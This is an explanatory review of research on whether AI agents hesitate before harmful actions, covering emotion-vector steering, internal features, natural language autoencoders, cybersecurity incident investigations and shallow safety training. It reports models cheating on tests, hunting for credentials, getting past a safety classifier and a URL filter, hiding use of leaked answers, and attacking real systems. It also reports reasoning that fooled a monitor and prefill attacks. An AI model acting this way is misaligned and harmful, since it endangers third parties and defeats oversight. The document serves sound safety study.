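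The vectors that made the model pause also have no obvious moral content. Frustration and perfectionism are not about the colleague whose files are at risk, and they would probably lead to extra checking before a harmless step too. The steering experiments are good evidence for hesitation, because destructive actions became less frequent when researchers made the model reason more often and more frequent when they made it reason less often. They are weaker evidence for moral deliberation, which would have to take place in the reasoning itself, because they did not test what that reasoning contained.

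#### What post-training changed

Post-training seems to have strengthened the tendency to check. When the researchers gave the pretrained and final models the same session texts, emotion vectors were similarly active in both, but the vectors for careful personas were more active in the final model.

In another test, the pretrained and final models both continued sessions in which a post-trained version had misbehaved. According to the readings in *Section 4b*, the final model took destructive actions about 13 percentage points less often than the pretrained one, but it cheated on tasks about 35 points more often and overstepped its instructions about 25 points more often. This choice of sessions would tend to make post-training look worse, so the decrease is more convincing than the increases. Anthropic could not trace these changes to particular internal patterns, though it linked some of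 them to training data that had rewarded very similar behavior.

### Emotion vectors and desperation

The emotion vectors follow a method from Anthropic's study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had that model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each with a character who experiences the emotion. An emotion's vector is the average activation for its stories minus the average across all the emotions. The researchers then removed components that also varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood. Anthropic uses "functional emotions" to mean behavior that these patterns influence and that resembles how a person behaves under the same emotion. It does not claim that the model feels anything.

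Desperation was most clearly linked to misconduct. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly, such as summing a list of numbers impossibly fast. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and peaked as the model considered a shortcut that would satisfy the tests without solving the general problem. It subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. Adding the vector made the model cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less often. The two vectors had the same effects on blackmail.

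Calm made Sonnet 4.5 behave better, while "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more destructive. Both results could be right, since the models and situations differed. Calm may help a model stuck on an impossible task accept failure rather than take any way out, but when a model already has a way forward, calm may remove the interruption it needs. Negative emotions also differ, since paranoia makes people watchful while desperation makes them take risks.

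That explanation is easy to give after seeing the results. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) objects that matching each kind of misconduct to a different emotion makes the theory hard to falsify. Peiris proposes that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or a clear path ahead. People describe these situations in emotional language, so vectors computed from emotional stories would partly detect them. This would explain why an emotion (paranoia) and a character trait (perfectionism) had the same effect on Mythos Preview, since both suggest a situation that calls for care.

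Another of Peiris's examples is less persuasive. When Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable, the "desperate" vector rose during its attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer anomalous if the vectors track functional emotions, but people also feel satisfied when they mistakenly think they have finished a task.

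Which account is right matters little for the question of hesitation, because under either one, steering along these vectors changes what the model does. It matters more for safety monitoring. Anthropic found that adding the "desperate" vector could increase cheating while the written reasoning stayed composed, so a monitor that checks only the text could miss the change. A monitor based on emotion vectors could also miss some dangerous situations if, as Peiris suspects, they have no close emotional counterpart. Concealment may be one of these, and Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid evidence of what it had done. Anthropic has published other kinds of analysis of those episodes.

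### A feature that can promote or prevent the same act

In one session, Mythos Preview had to fix a bug and submit a digitally signed change, but it lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and tried to extract them from another running program's memory. A feature that Anthropic labels "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off during the session and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

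Amplifying this feature made the model more cautious, though one might expect it to become more reckless. According to the chart readings in *Section 4b*, the share of reruns in which the model kept searching for credentials fell from about 90 percent to almost none, while refusals rose to nearly 100 percent. The model described the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but in that case the model worked on the task by ordinary means and never considered looking for the credentials in this way.

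In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misconduct more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusal. Anthropic proposes that features like this one represent both the idea of a forbidden act and a negative judgment of it. A weak signal makes the idea more available, and a strong one brings the judgment into play. An invented formula shows how these effects could combine. If a is the feature's activity, let

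push toward the act = 2a − a²

The push is 1 at a = 1, which makes the act more likely, and −3 at a = 3, which keeps the model from acting. Similarly, in languages with little training text, models' internal signal for harm was often too weak to produce a refusal.

Only the refusals resemble hesitation, because a model that never thinks of stealing credentials has nothing to hesitate about. A test that counted only thefts would give the same score to a model that refuses to steal and one that never thinks of it. The two could behave very differently later, for instance if a user suggested the theft.

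Anthropic calls the mechanism behind these refusals a "guilt/refusal circuit." The refusals are well supported, but there is little evidence of guilt. The emotion vectors most similar to the feature were "hateful," "disgusted" and "enraged," each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. That is higher than expected for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the resemblance is still weak, and these emotions are closer to hostility than to remorse. Another useful test would be to amplify the feature in a session with harmless code. If the model refused there too, the added vector might simply make any task look dangerous.

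### Registering a wrong and going on

Researchers noticed another feature in Mythos Preview, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing," in a training episode where the model had to make a change that involved deleting files. Because of a bug, the model had no tool for deleting them, so it decided to empty them instead. The guilt feature was active while the model considered this plan, which it then carried out.

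A model that predicts human writing needs some representation of guilt, because guilty people write and act differently from innocent ones. Activity in this feature is therefore evidence that the model associated its plan with guilt or wrongdoing, but not that it felt guilty. A functional analogue of guilt would also have to do some of what guilt does in people, such as making them less likely to carry out a plan or more likely to confess. Anthropic did not report steering this feature, and in the episode it describes, the model acted even though the feature was active.

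It's not clear that the model did anything wrong, since emptying the files was a valid solution to the task. Anthropic was more worried that rewarding the model for an action it represents as wrong could teach it to disregard that representation in other situations.

The transgression was clearer when a safety classifier, a separate program that screens the agent's actions, stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned a version that left the setting out but included a place for the user to add it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote this, although the text mentioned none of them. These internal signs that it was getting around a rule did not stop the model, and it wrote a clean script only after the classifier blocked that version too.

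In another session, the user had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. This is useful evidence that the features are selective, because they responded to the leak and not to the forbidden records being nearby.

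The model used the leaked answer anyway, and it widened the margin of error it reported so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight." Features for avoiding suspicion were active, along with one for rationalizing theft. The model reasoned before acting, and this affected what it did, but the reasoning was about how to avoid looking guilty. Anthropic saw this kind of cover-up only rarely, and not in the final model.

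Anthropic speculates that when the model searched for credentials, its drive to complete the user's task outweighed its assessment of the risk. Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were active alongside the ones for danger, but this does not show that the model compared the two considerations. A more direct test would be to weaken the persistence features and check whether the model then stopped.

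### Putting activations into words

For several of these episodes, the researchers also used written descriptions of the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present the method behind them. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives a single activation h and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction ĥ. The measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance explained,

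FVE = 1 − mean(‖h − ĥ‖²) / mean(‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions preserved much of the information in the activations.

However, the training doesn't directly reward true statements, and the descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more often true.

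They could check these claims against the text the model had read. They could not check a claim that the model knows it is cheating in this way, so they also tested some descriptions by intervening on the model. When a description suggested that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit," they rewrote it to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so at least some descriptions capture information that can influence the output.

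However, the verbalizer is itself a capable language model and might infer a plausible story from a few hints. Before the main training, it learned from summaries in which Claude guessed what a model reading a passage would be "thinking" about. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines how much the descriptions depend on these guesses, for example by having Claude write a love of Carthage into the guesses. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ask more generally whether such descriptions reveal anything special about the studied model's internals.

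#### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, relies more heavily on these autoencoders. According to its executive summary, the model sometimes acts recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals and is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The detailed findings limit this claim to "some cases."

In one case, Mythos 5 needed data from a website, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the address into fragments that the filter would not recognize. The verbalizer described this as a deliberate trick to get past the filter, which adds little because splitting the address had hardly any other purpose. The verbalizer was more informative when the model gave a detailed account of an image that was missing from its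 input. Nothing in the answer suggested doubt, but the verbalizer repeatedly described the model as making things up.

Mythos 5 did stop in one test that began with part of a harmful answer written as if by the model. It continued briefly, then acknowledged that it had produced harmful content and declined to go on. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned that the user might be testing it. Anthropic could not tell whether this suspicion contributed to the refusal, which looked from the outside like hesitation about harm. If the suspicion did contribute, the model might be less likely to stop in real use.

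Anthropic cautions that these descriptions can be hallucinated and that, by themselves, they show only that the model associates its situation with a concept. An automated investigator found the cases by searching suspicious records for mismatches between the model's activations and its stated reasoning, so the cases do not show how common such mismatches are. Still, like the results from Mythos Preview, they indicate that a model can register that an action breaks a rule and take it anyway.

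#### Who can check the results

Anthropic studied its own models, and nobody outside the company can repeat the work without the early model versions, their activations and the private coding sessions. Anthropic also chose which episodes to publish. Many are unflattering, so the company is less likely to have selected them to reassure readers, but outsiders cannot tell how typical they are. Peiris notes that Anthropic already has the tools for the proposed comparison and may have the results.

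Outsiders can test the methods because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for open models. Outsiders could also repeat the main experiment on an open coding agent, using equally difficult but harmless sessions as a control.

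## Incident investigations of deliberation that failed to prevent harm

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skills by having a model find a piece of secret data on a fictional company's machines. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The models wrote out their reasoning throughout, so Anthropic could read what they had written before each harmful step and rerun parts of the sessions with altered evidence.

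Anthropic described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognized a real target. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward deciding that the environment was simulated, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their task. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

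### How Mythos 5 settled its doubt

Mythos 5 planned to win its exercise by publishing a malicious software package that it expected one of the fictional company's employees to install. The plan required an account on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. While trying to register, it noticed bot protection that "smells like the REAL internet." It wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay." It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because it didn't recognize the authorities that issued the site's security certificates and the system date was in 2026. The certificates were genuine, and the date was correct. Fifteen outside systems later installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

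This passage has the form of moral deliberation because Mythos 5 identified what would make the step wrong and based its decision on whether that was the case. Its moral premise was sound, but it got a fact wrong. Most moral dilemmas that researchers give models state the relevant facts in the prompt, so they would not expose this kind of failure.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, by itself, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs real. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in its reasoning after only about 1 percent of actions. It treated the evidence as part of a simulation after 72 percent and didn't address the question after 27 percent.

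The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model in the incident. The separate copies had a direct question to answer, and they had not read the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusts that assurance should discount some signs of the real internet. But the discount has limits. Suppose the assurance makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new piece of evidence is independent of the others and three times as likely to appear on the real internet. After n pieces,

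odds of real to simulated = 3ⁿ : 99

These numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly evidence adds up. After three pieces of evidence, the odds in favor of the real internet are 27 to 99, so a simulation is still the better guess. After five, they are 243 to 99. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. Its evidence was not all independent, since a single thorough simulation could explain many signs at once, but the model never ran systematic tests to tell the two possibilities apart.

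The model's answers to questions also became less consistent with the evidence. Anthropic paused the session at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88 percent shortly after the model committed to the upload. It had dropped to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The software compacted the session twice, replacing its long history with a summary, and the share rose again to about 40 percent after the second compaction. The accumulated history may have kept the model from acknowledging the possibility, although the first compaction had no such effect.

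When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, the model had estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2 percent or less.

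Even the lower figure is a poor reason to go ahead. If winning the exercise gains 1 point and attacking strangers loses 100, a 2 percent chance of attacking strangers is an expected loss of 2 points, which is more than winning would gain. The model also wrote, more reasonably, that its immediate step was only to register an account. But its reasoning was mostly about the probability, when the possible harm was large enough that it should have checked.

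### Evidence that changed the words but not the action

Anthropic next tested whether stronger evidence that the target was real would have stopped Mythos 5. It went back to the point just before the model committed to the upload, added signs of a real internet to the preceding output, and resampled five turns. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent, so the written doubt wasn't hesitation. In one run, the model wrote that the site looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless."

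When the output included a line stating that the address was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model's behavior therefore depended on whether the target was real, but only when the evidence was close to certain, and real systems rarely provide such clear evidence.

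#### The momentum effect

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the reminder was the most recent message, it stopped in 90 percent of replays. That rate fell to 55 percent when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45 percent with two turns and 40 percent with three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

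Distance alone may not explain the decline. The turns after the reminder presumably came from the original session, where the model continued its attack. If so, the model was reading a record in which it had apparently already ignored the reminder, and it might have continued to attack to be consistent. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing those turns with three turns of harmless work. Under either explanation, a coding agent that reads a rule about deleting files at the start of a long session could be much less likely to follow it hours later, so a check immediately before each deletion would protect the files better.

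### A long deliberation with the wrong answer

The second incident involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether this internet was real. Unlike Mythos 5, it ran tests. Some results, such as genuine security certificates, indicated that it was on the real internet, while others, such as implausibly fast replies, seemed to indicate that it was not. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then attacked machines near its target's address, believing they were other contestants' targets, and got into one that belonged to an outside organization.

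Bias seems to have affected this deliberation too. Separate copies judged 66 percent of the same evidence to be evidence of a real internet, while the model's own reasoning had put the figure at only 31 percent. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75 percent of the time, so its original conclusion was typical. In further replays that supplied only unambiguous evidence of a real internet, the model left its targets alone but always began to search for others that might be simulated. The bias seems to have come from the need for a target, and more thinking gave the model more opportunities to find one.

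Hundreds of actions later, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Anthropic had found this outcome encouraging in July. But in reruns from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced the rate to zero, so the name did matter.

A low rate per attempt could still add up. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5 percent chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping within n stretches would be

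1 − 0.945ⁿ

which passes one half after 130 actions and reaches about 90 percent after 400. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they are strongly correlated, a run that hasn't stopped early might never stop. And an intruder that stops after 400 actions can do a lot of damage first.

Anthropic then wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it. When the inserted text stated that the target was real, the model backed off in every rerun. It backed off in 14 percent of reruns after a neutral opening, and in none after an opening stating that the internet was simulated. These results suggest that the model's written conclusions controlled its actions, much as inserted verdicts changed GPT-OSS-20B's choices in a maze. The reasoning could still fail to prevent harm because the model so rarely reached the right conclusion.

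#### Models that could not quit

The research model had no way to give up. Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end the task with a command, without penalty, if it could justify that a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. The model then quit within four turns in every rerun that started when it found its target gone, and within ten turns in 40 percent of the reruns that started when it was deliberating about the internet.

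Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was somewhat hesitant to engage systems that might be real. A simpler explanation is that the task was broken and the instructions let the model exit broken tasks. To tell these explanations apart, the exercise would need a working target that might belong to an outsider.

The fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, shows that a model can repeatedly try to quit a task without worrying about harm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort. The command failed because of another configuration error, and so did seven later attempts. The model eventually broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. It raised the possibility that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise in only 1 percent of its reasoning passages, and it questioned whether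 it had permission in none of them. The model tried to quit because the task was impossible, but if the command had worked, it would probably have prevented the intrusion.

### The question that Opus 4.7 didn't ask

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, recognized in writing that the company's website was real, and attacked it anyway. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. When Anthropic paused the session to ask, the model said in 89 percent of its answers that the company was real and in 75 percent that it had authorization. It usually assumed that the company had made an arrangement with the organizers.

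Experiments on this incident separately tested the effects of two facts that bear on whether the attack was wrong. When Anthropic added a domain record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still engaged with the site in 67 percent of reruns, compared with 69 percent without the record. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and nearly all the remaining activity was reading rather than changing data or breaking in. A firmer note from the user stopped the model from engaging with the site at all.

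A professional security tester is right to care about authorization, and Opus 4.7's behavior responded strongly to information about it when someone supplied it. But the model almost never sought that information itself. It questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning in 1.5 percent of reruns. The prepackaged moral tests that Kilov and colleagues criticize would miss this weakness.

When Anthropic asked a second question, about who exactly had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The wording leads toward that answer, so this is weak evidence about what the model had thought earlier. But it suggests that requiring an agent to name the source of its permission before a risky step could help.

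### Signs of unspoken doubt

Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5 internally represented its targets as real while writing that they were simulated, which would make its reasoning look less like an honest mistake. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19 percent), a description from a natural language autoencoder indicated that something was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2 percent in matched text.

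These differences are small, and Anthropic calls them inconclusive by themselves. Describing a payment page as real may mean only that the page had loaded properly, which would also happen in a good simulation.

The autoencoders also produced descriptions of rationalization, such as "building a justification for continuing." Stable signals of this kind appeared in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told Anthropic that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. Anthropic points out that the description may only summarize the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated. For the research model, Anthropic found such signals in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then continued, and in none of the answers in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped. However, the answers in which it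 stopped contained no argument for continuing, so the same difference would be expected if the descriptions only summarized the text.

Behavioral evidence of concealment is also modest. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the question promised that operators would not read its reply, and in 13 percent otherwise. A model that was hiding the truth might be expected to admit it more often than that when promised privacy. The results fit a model whose statements shift with the situation at least as well as they fit one that is hiding a settled belief.

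Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, which misled one of Anthropic's monitors into classifying the activity as harmless. The monitor, a language model that reviews records of an agent's work after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them.

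### Judging one way and acting another

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident in July 2026 with Mythos 5, which it had intentionally given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the change. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

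Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this incident by editing the summary the model used to resume its work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the plan. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every simulated run. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

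This gap between judgment and action is far larger than the one in Reblitz-Richardson's hospital scenario. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Asking about harm also draws a model's attention to it, and the models often didn't raise the subject themselves. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so the other attacks were not failures of moral deliberation.

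The 16 additions to the summary had less effect than the single line that stopped Mythos 5's upload in Anthropic's experiment. The two tests differ in many ways, but the momentum effect may partly explain the gap. Anthropic's line was in the latest output, while the additions were in a summary after which the model could take up to 50 turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues also argue that Mythos 5's errors were motivated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. This is partly to be expected, because a model that usually reaches one conclusion will produce most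 of its bad arguments for that conclusion. The stronger evidence is that less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, which rules out a lack of ability as the explanation.

### Newer models

Both organizations then built simulated versions of the incidents and tested other models in them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved. The first two columns come from Anthropic and the third from Järviniemi and colleagues.

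| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave a sandbox in other technical work | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The first and third columns differ so much for the newer models partly because Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including using a fake identity, and because its automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 did much worse than its successors on every measure.

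Whether the successors hesitate more is less clear. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, which would make the rates too high as a guide to behavior on real systems. Suspecting an alignment test could make the rates too low. The newer Claude models in AISI's study often had this suspicion, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs.

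The models' stated reasons for not completing an attack are more informative than the rates. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Opus 5 called one such attack "not something I will do." Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. GPT-5.5 never attempted to deliver malicious code, but this was mostly not due to moral hesitation, and a model with better technical skills might not show the same restraint. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 percent of runs, but this figure is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

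Anthropic also gave newer models the original sessions and sampled one further turn from each. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the upload, Opus 5 declined every time and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 almost never declined at the point where the research model had begun to attack its neighbors, so its caution apparently depended a lot on the details of the case.

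### Where the bias may have come from

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. A language model grader flagged mild forms of it in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0 percent of the late ones. Most often, Mythos 5 recognized an instruction and then reasoned that the automated grading wouldn't check it. Since the rate didn't rise, training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded this reasoning.

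About 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes more closely resembled the incident. In these, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act because the website was only a simulation. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The model was right that these websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that because so much training takes place in simulations, its models may lean toward assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. A model could then learn that the world is usually simulated and that nothing matters in a simulation, beliefs that are harmless in training but dangerous together.

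A decision about Mythos 5's training probably made matters worse. Anthropic trained two versions, the first partly in a few environments where a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Training for the second version left these environments out and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, its alignment scores were only slightly lower, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those environments a mistake.

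The evidence comes from a later experiment in which Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained a variant of it with a broader set of alignment environments. Anthropic then scored each model's reasoning for bias in 60 simulated runs, from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased). The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the variant 2.8. The scenarios resembled the incidents, so the improvement might be smaller in other situations.

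The penalty for questions should be tested separately, which this comparison doesn't do. Asking the user is the most natural way for an agent to hesitate. Even a penalty that applies only to unnecessary questions could discourage necessary ones, because an agent often can't know whether a question was necessary until it gets the answer.

### What investigators can learn from incidents

Anthropic found these cases by searching for models that had reached the internet, then checking whether they had caused harm. It eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. This kind of search can't show how often deliberation prevents harm, because when deliberation leads a model to abandon its plan, there is no incident to find. Estimating that rate would require every run in which a model faced a comparable decision, including those that ended without harm.

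A case can establish that a certain failure is possible. Anthropic had never tested an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no solution within its scope, so its audits had missed how badly Mythos 5 would behave in one. Cases also supply realistic starting points for experiments. For example, a stop that looked like good judgment in July occurred in only 5.5 percent of reruns. But the reruns are biased too, because they begin in the middle of a session that already contains misconduct, and a model may continue that pattern even if it would rarely have started it.

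The investigators also relied heavily on language models to classify thousands of passages of reasoning, and Anthropic was assessing its own products. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organization, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR too. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published findings on the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an earlier agreement and drew only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 upload, however, so outsiders can already check how the model reasoned past its doubt in that case.

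## Training experiments on making caution hold in new situations

Mythos 5 wrote that a real attack was not acceptable and then carried one out, in a kind of situation that Anthropic had never tested. Developers cannot train a model on every such situation, so the caution it learns has to carry over to new ones. Training could improve how well the model recognizes harm, or make it more likely to act on that recognition. It could also change only how the model words its refusals, in which case the model would do well on tests that resemble its training data but might fail elsewhere.

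### Caution in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that the safety training of the time mainly affected how an answer began. They compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the pretrained versions, which had no safety training. Both versions processed the same harmful answers, and at each position k the researchers measured how far apart the two sets of next-token predictions were, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

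D(k) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, q(v) is the pretrained model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens matter at the first position, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. If the chat model gives them 99 and 1 percent and the pretrained model gives them 20 and 80 percent, D is about 1.54. If the chat model later gives two tokens 60 and 40 percent and the pretrained model gives them 50 percent each, D is only 0.02. In the real models, divergence was also far higher in the first few tokens than afterward. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as a model without safety training would.

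The opening words of an answer could alone produce most of the safety. Llama 2's chat version began 96 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize." When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained version begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot," its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. The pretrained version had seen many refusals in its training text and continued this one in the usual way, without learning anything about harm from those few words.

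Caution of this kind is fragile for a reason that is easy to write down:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The second factor then stays as high as before, so the model is likely to continue a harmful answer if anything gets it past its opening. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat version produced harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0 percent. The caution was also easy to train away. Six steps of further training on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and this training changed the predictions for the opening tokens most.

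Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers rarely start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the harmful text that a grader could penalize.

To fix this, they wrote the missing examples themselves. In each, a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens, often mid-thought, and a refusal follows. They further trained the Llama 2 chat model on such examples for 256 harmful requests, along with harmless requests and the model's original answers to them. The model then continued harmfully in only 2.8 percent of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 4.5 percent when given 40. It also became more robust to attacks that do not supply an opening, though one still succeeded 18.4 percent of the time,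 down from 36.5 percent. The quality of its ordinary answers fell only slightly.

A model that breaks off a harmful answer has an ability that the original model lacked, and this ability is closer to hesitation than a fixed opening phrase is. The tests do not show whether the model would still stop after several pages, because all of the supplied openings were shorter than the longest ones in training.

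#### What was missing

Later work suggests that the shallow models were better at recognizing harm than at acting on that recognition. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, reinserted them partway through a response, and read the model's activations there. Activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless responses much better than those at the last ordinary token, and the separation improved as the response grew longer. Probing activations cannot show that the model uses this information. But Qi and colleagues' small set of recovery examples would hardly have been enough to teach a model what harm is, and could plausibly have taught it to act on a signal it already had.

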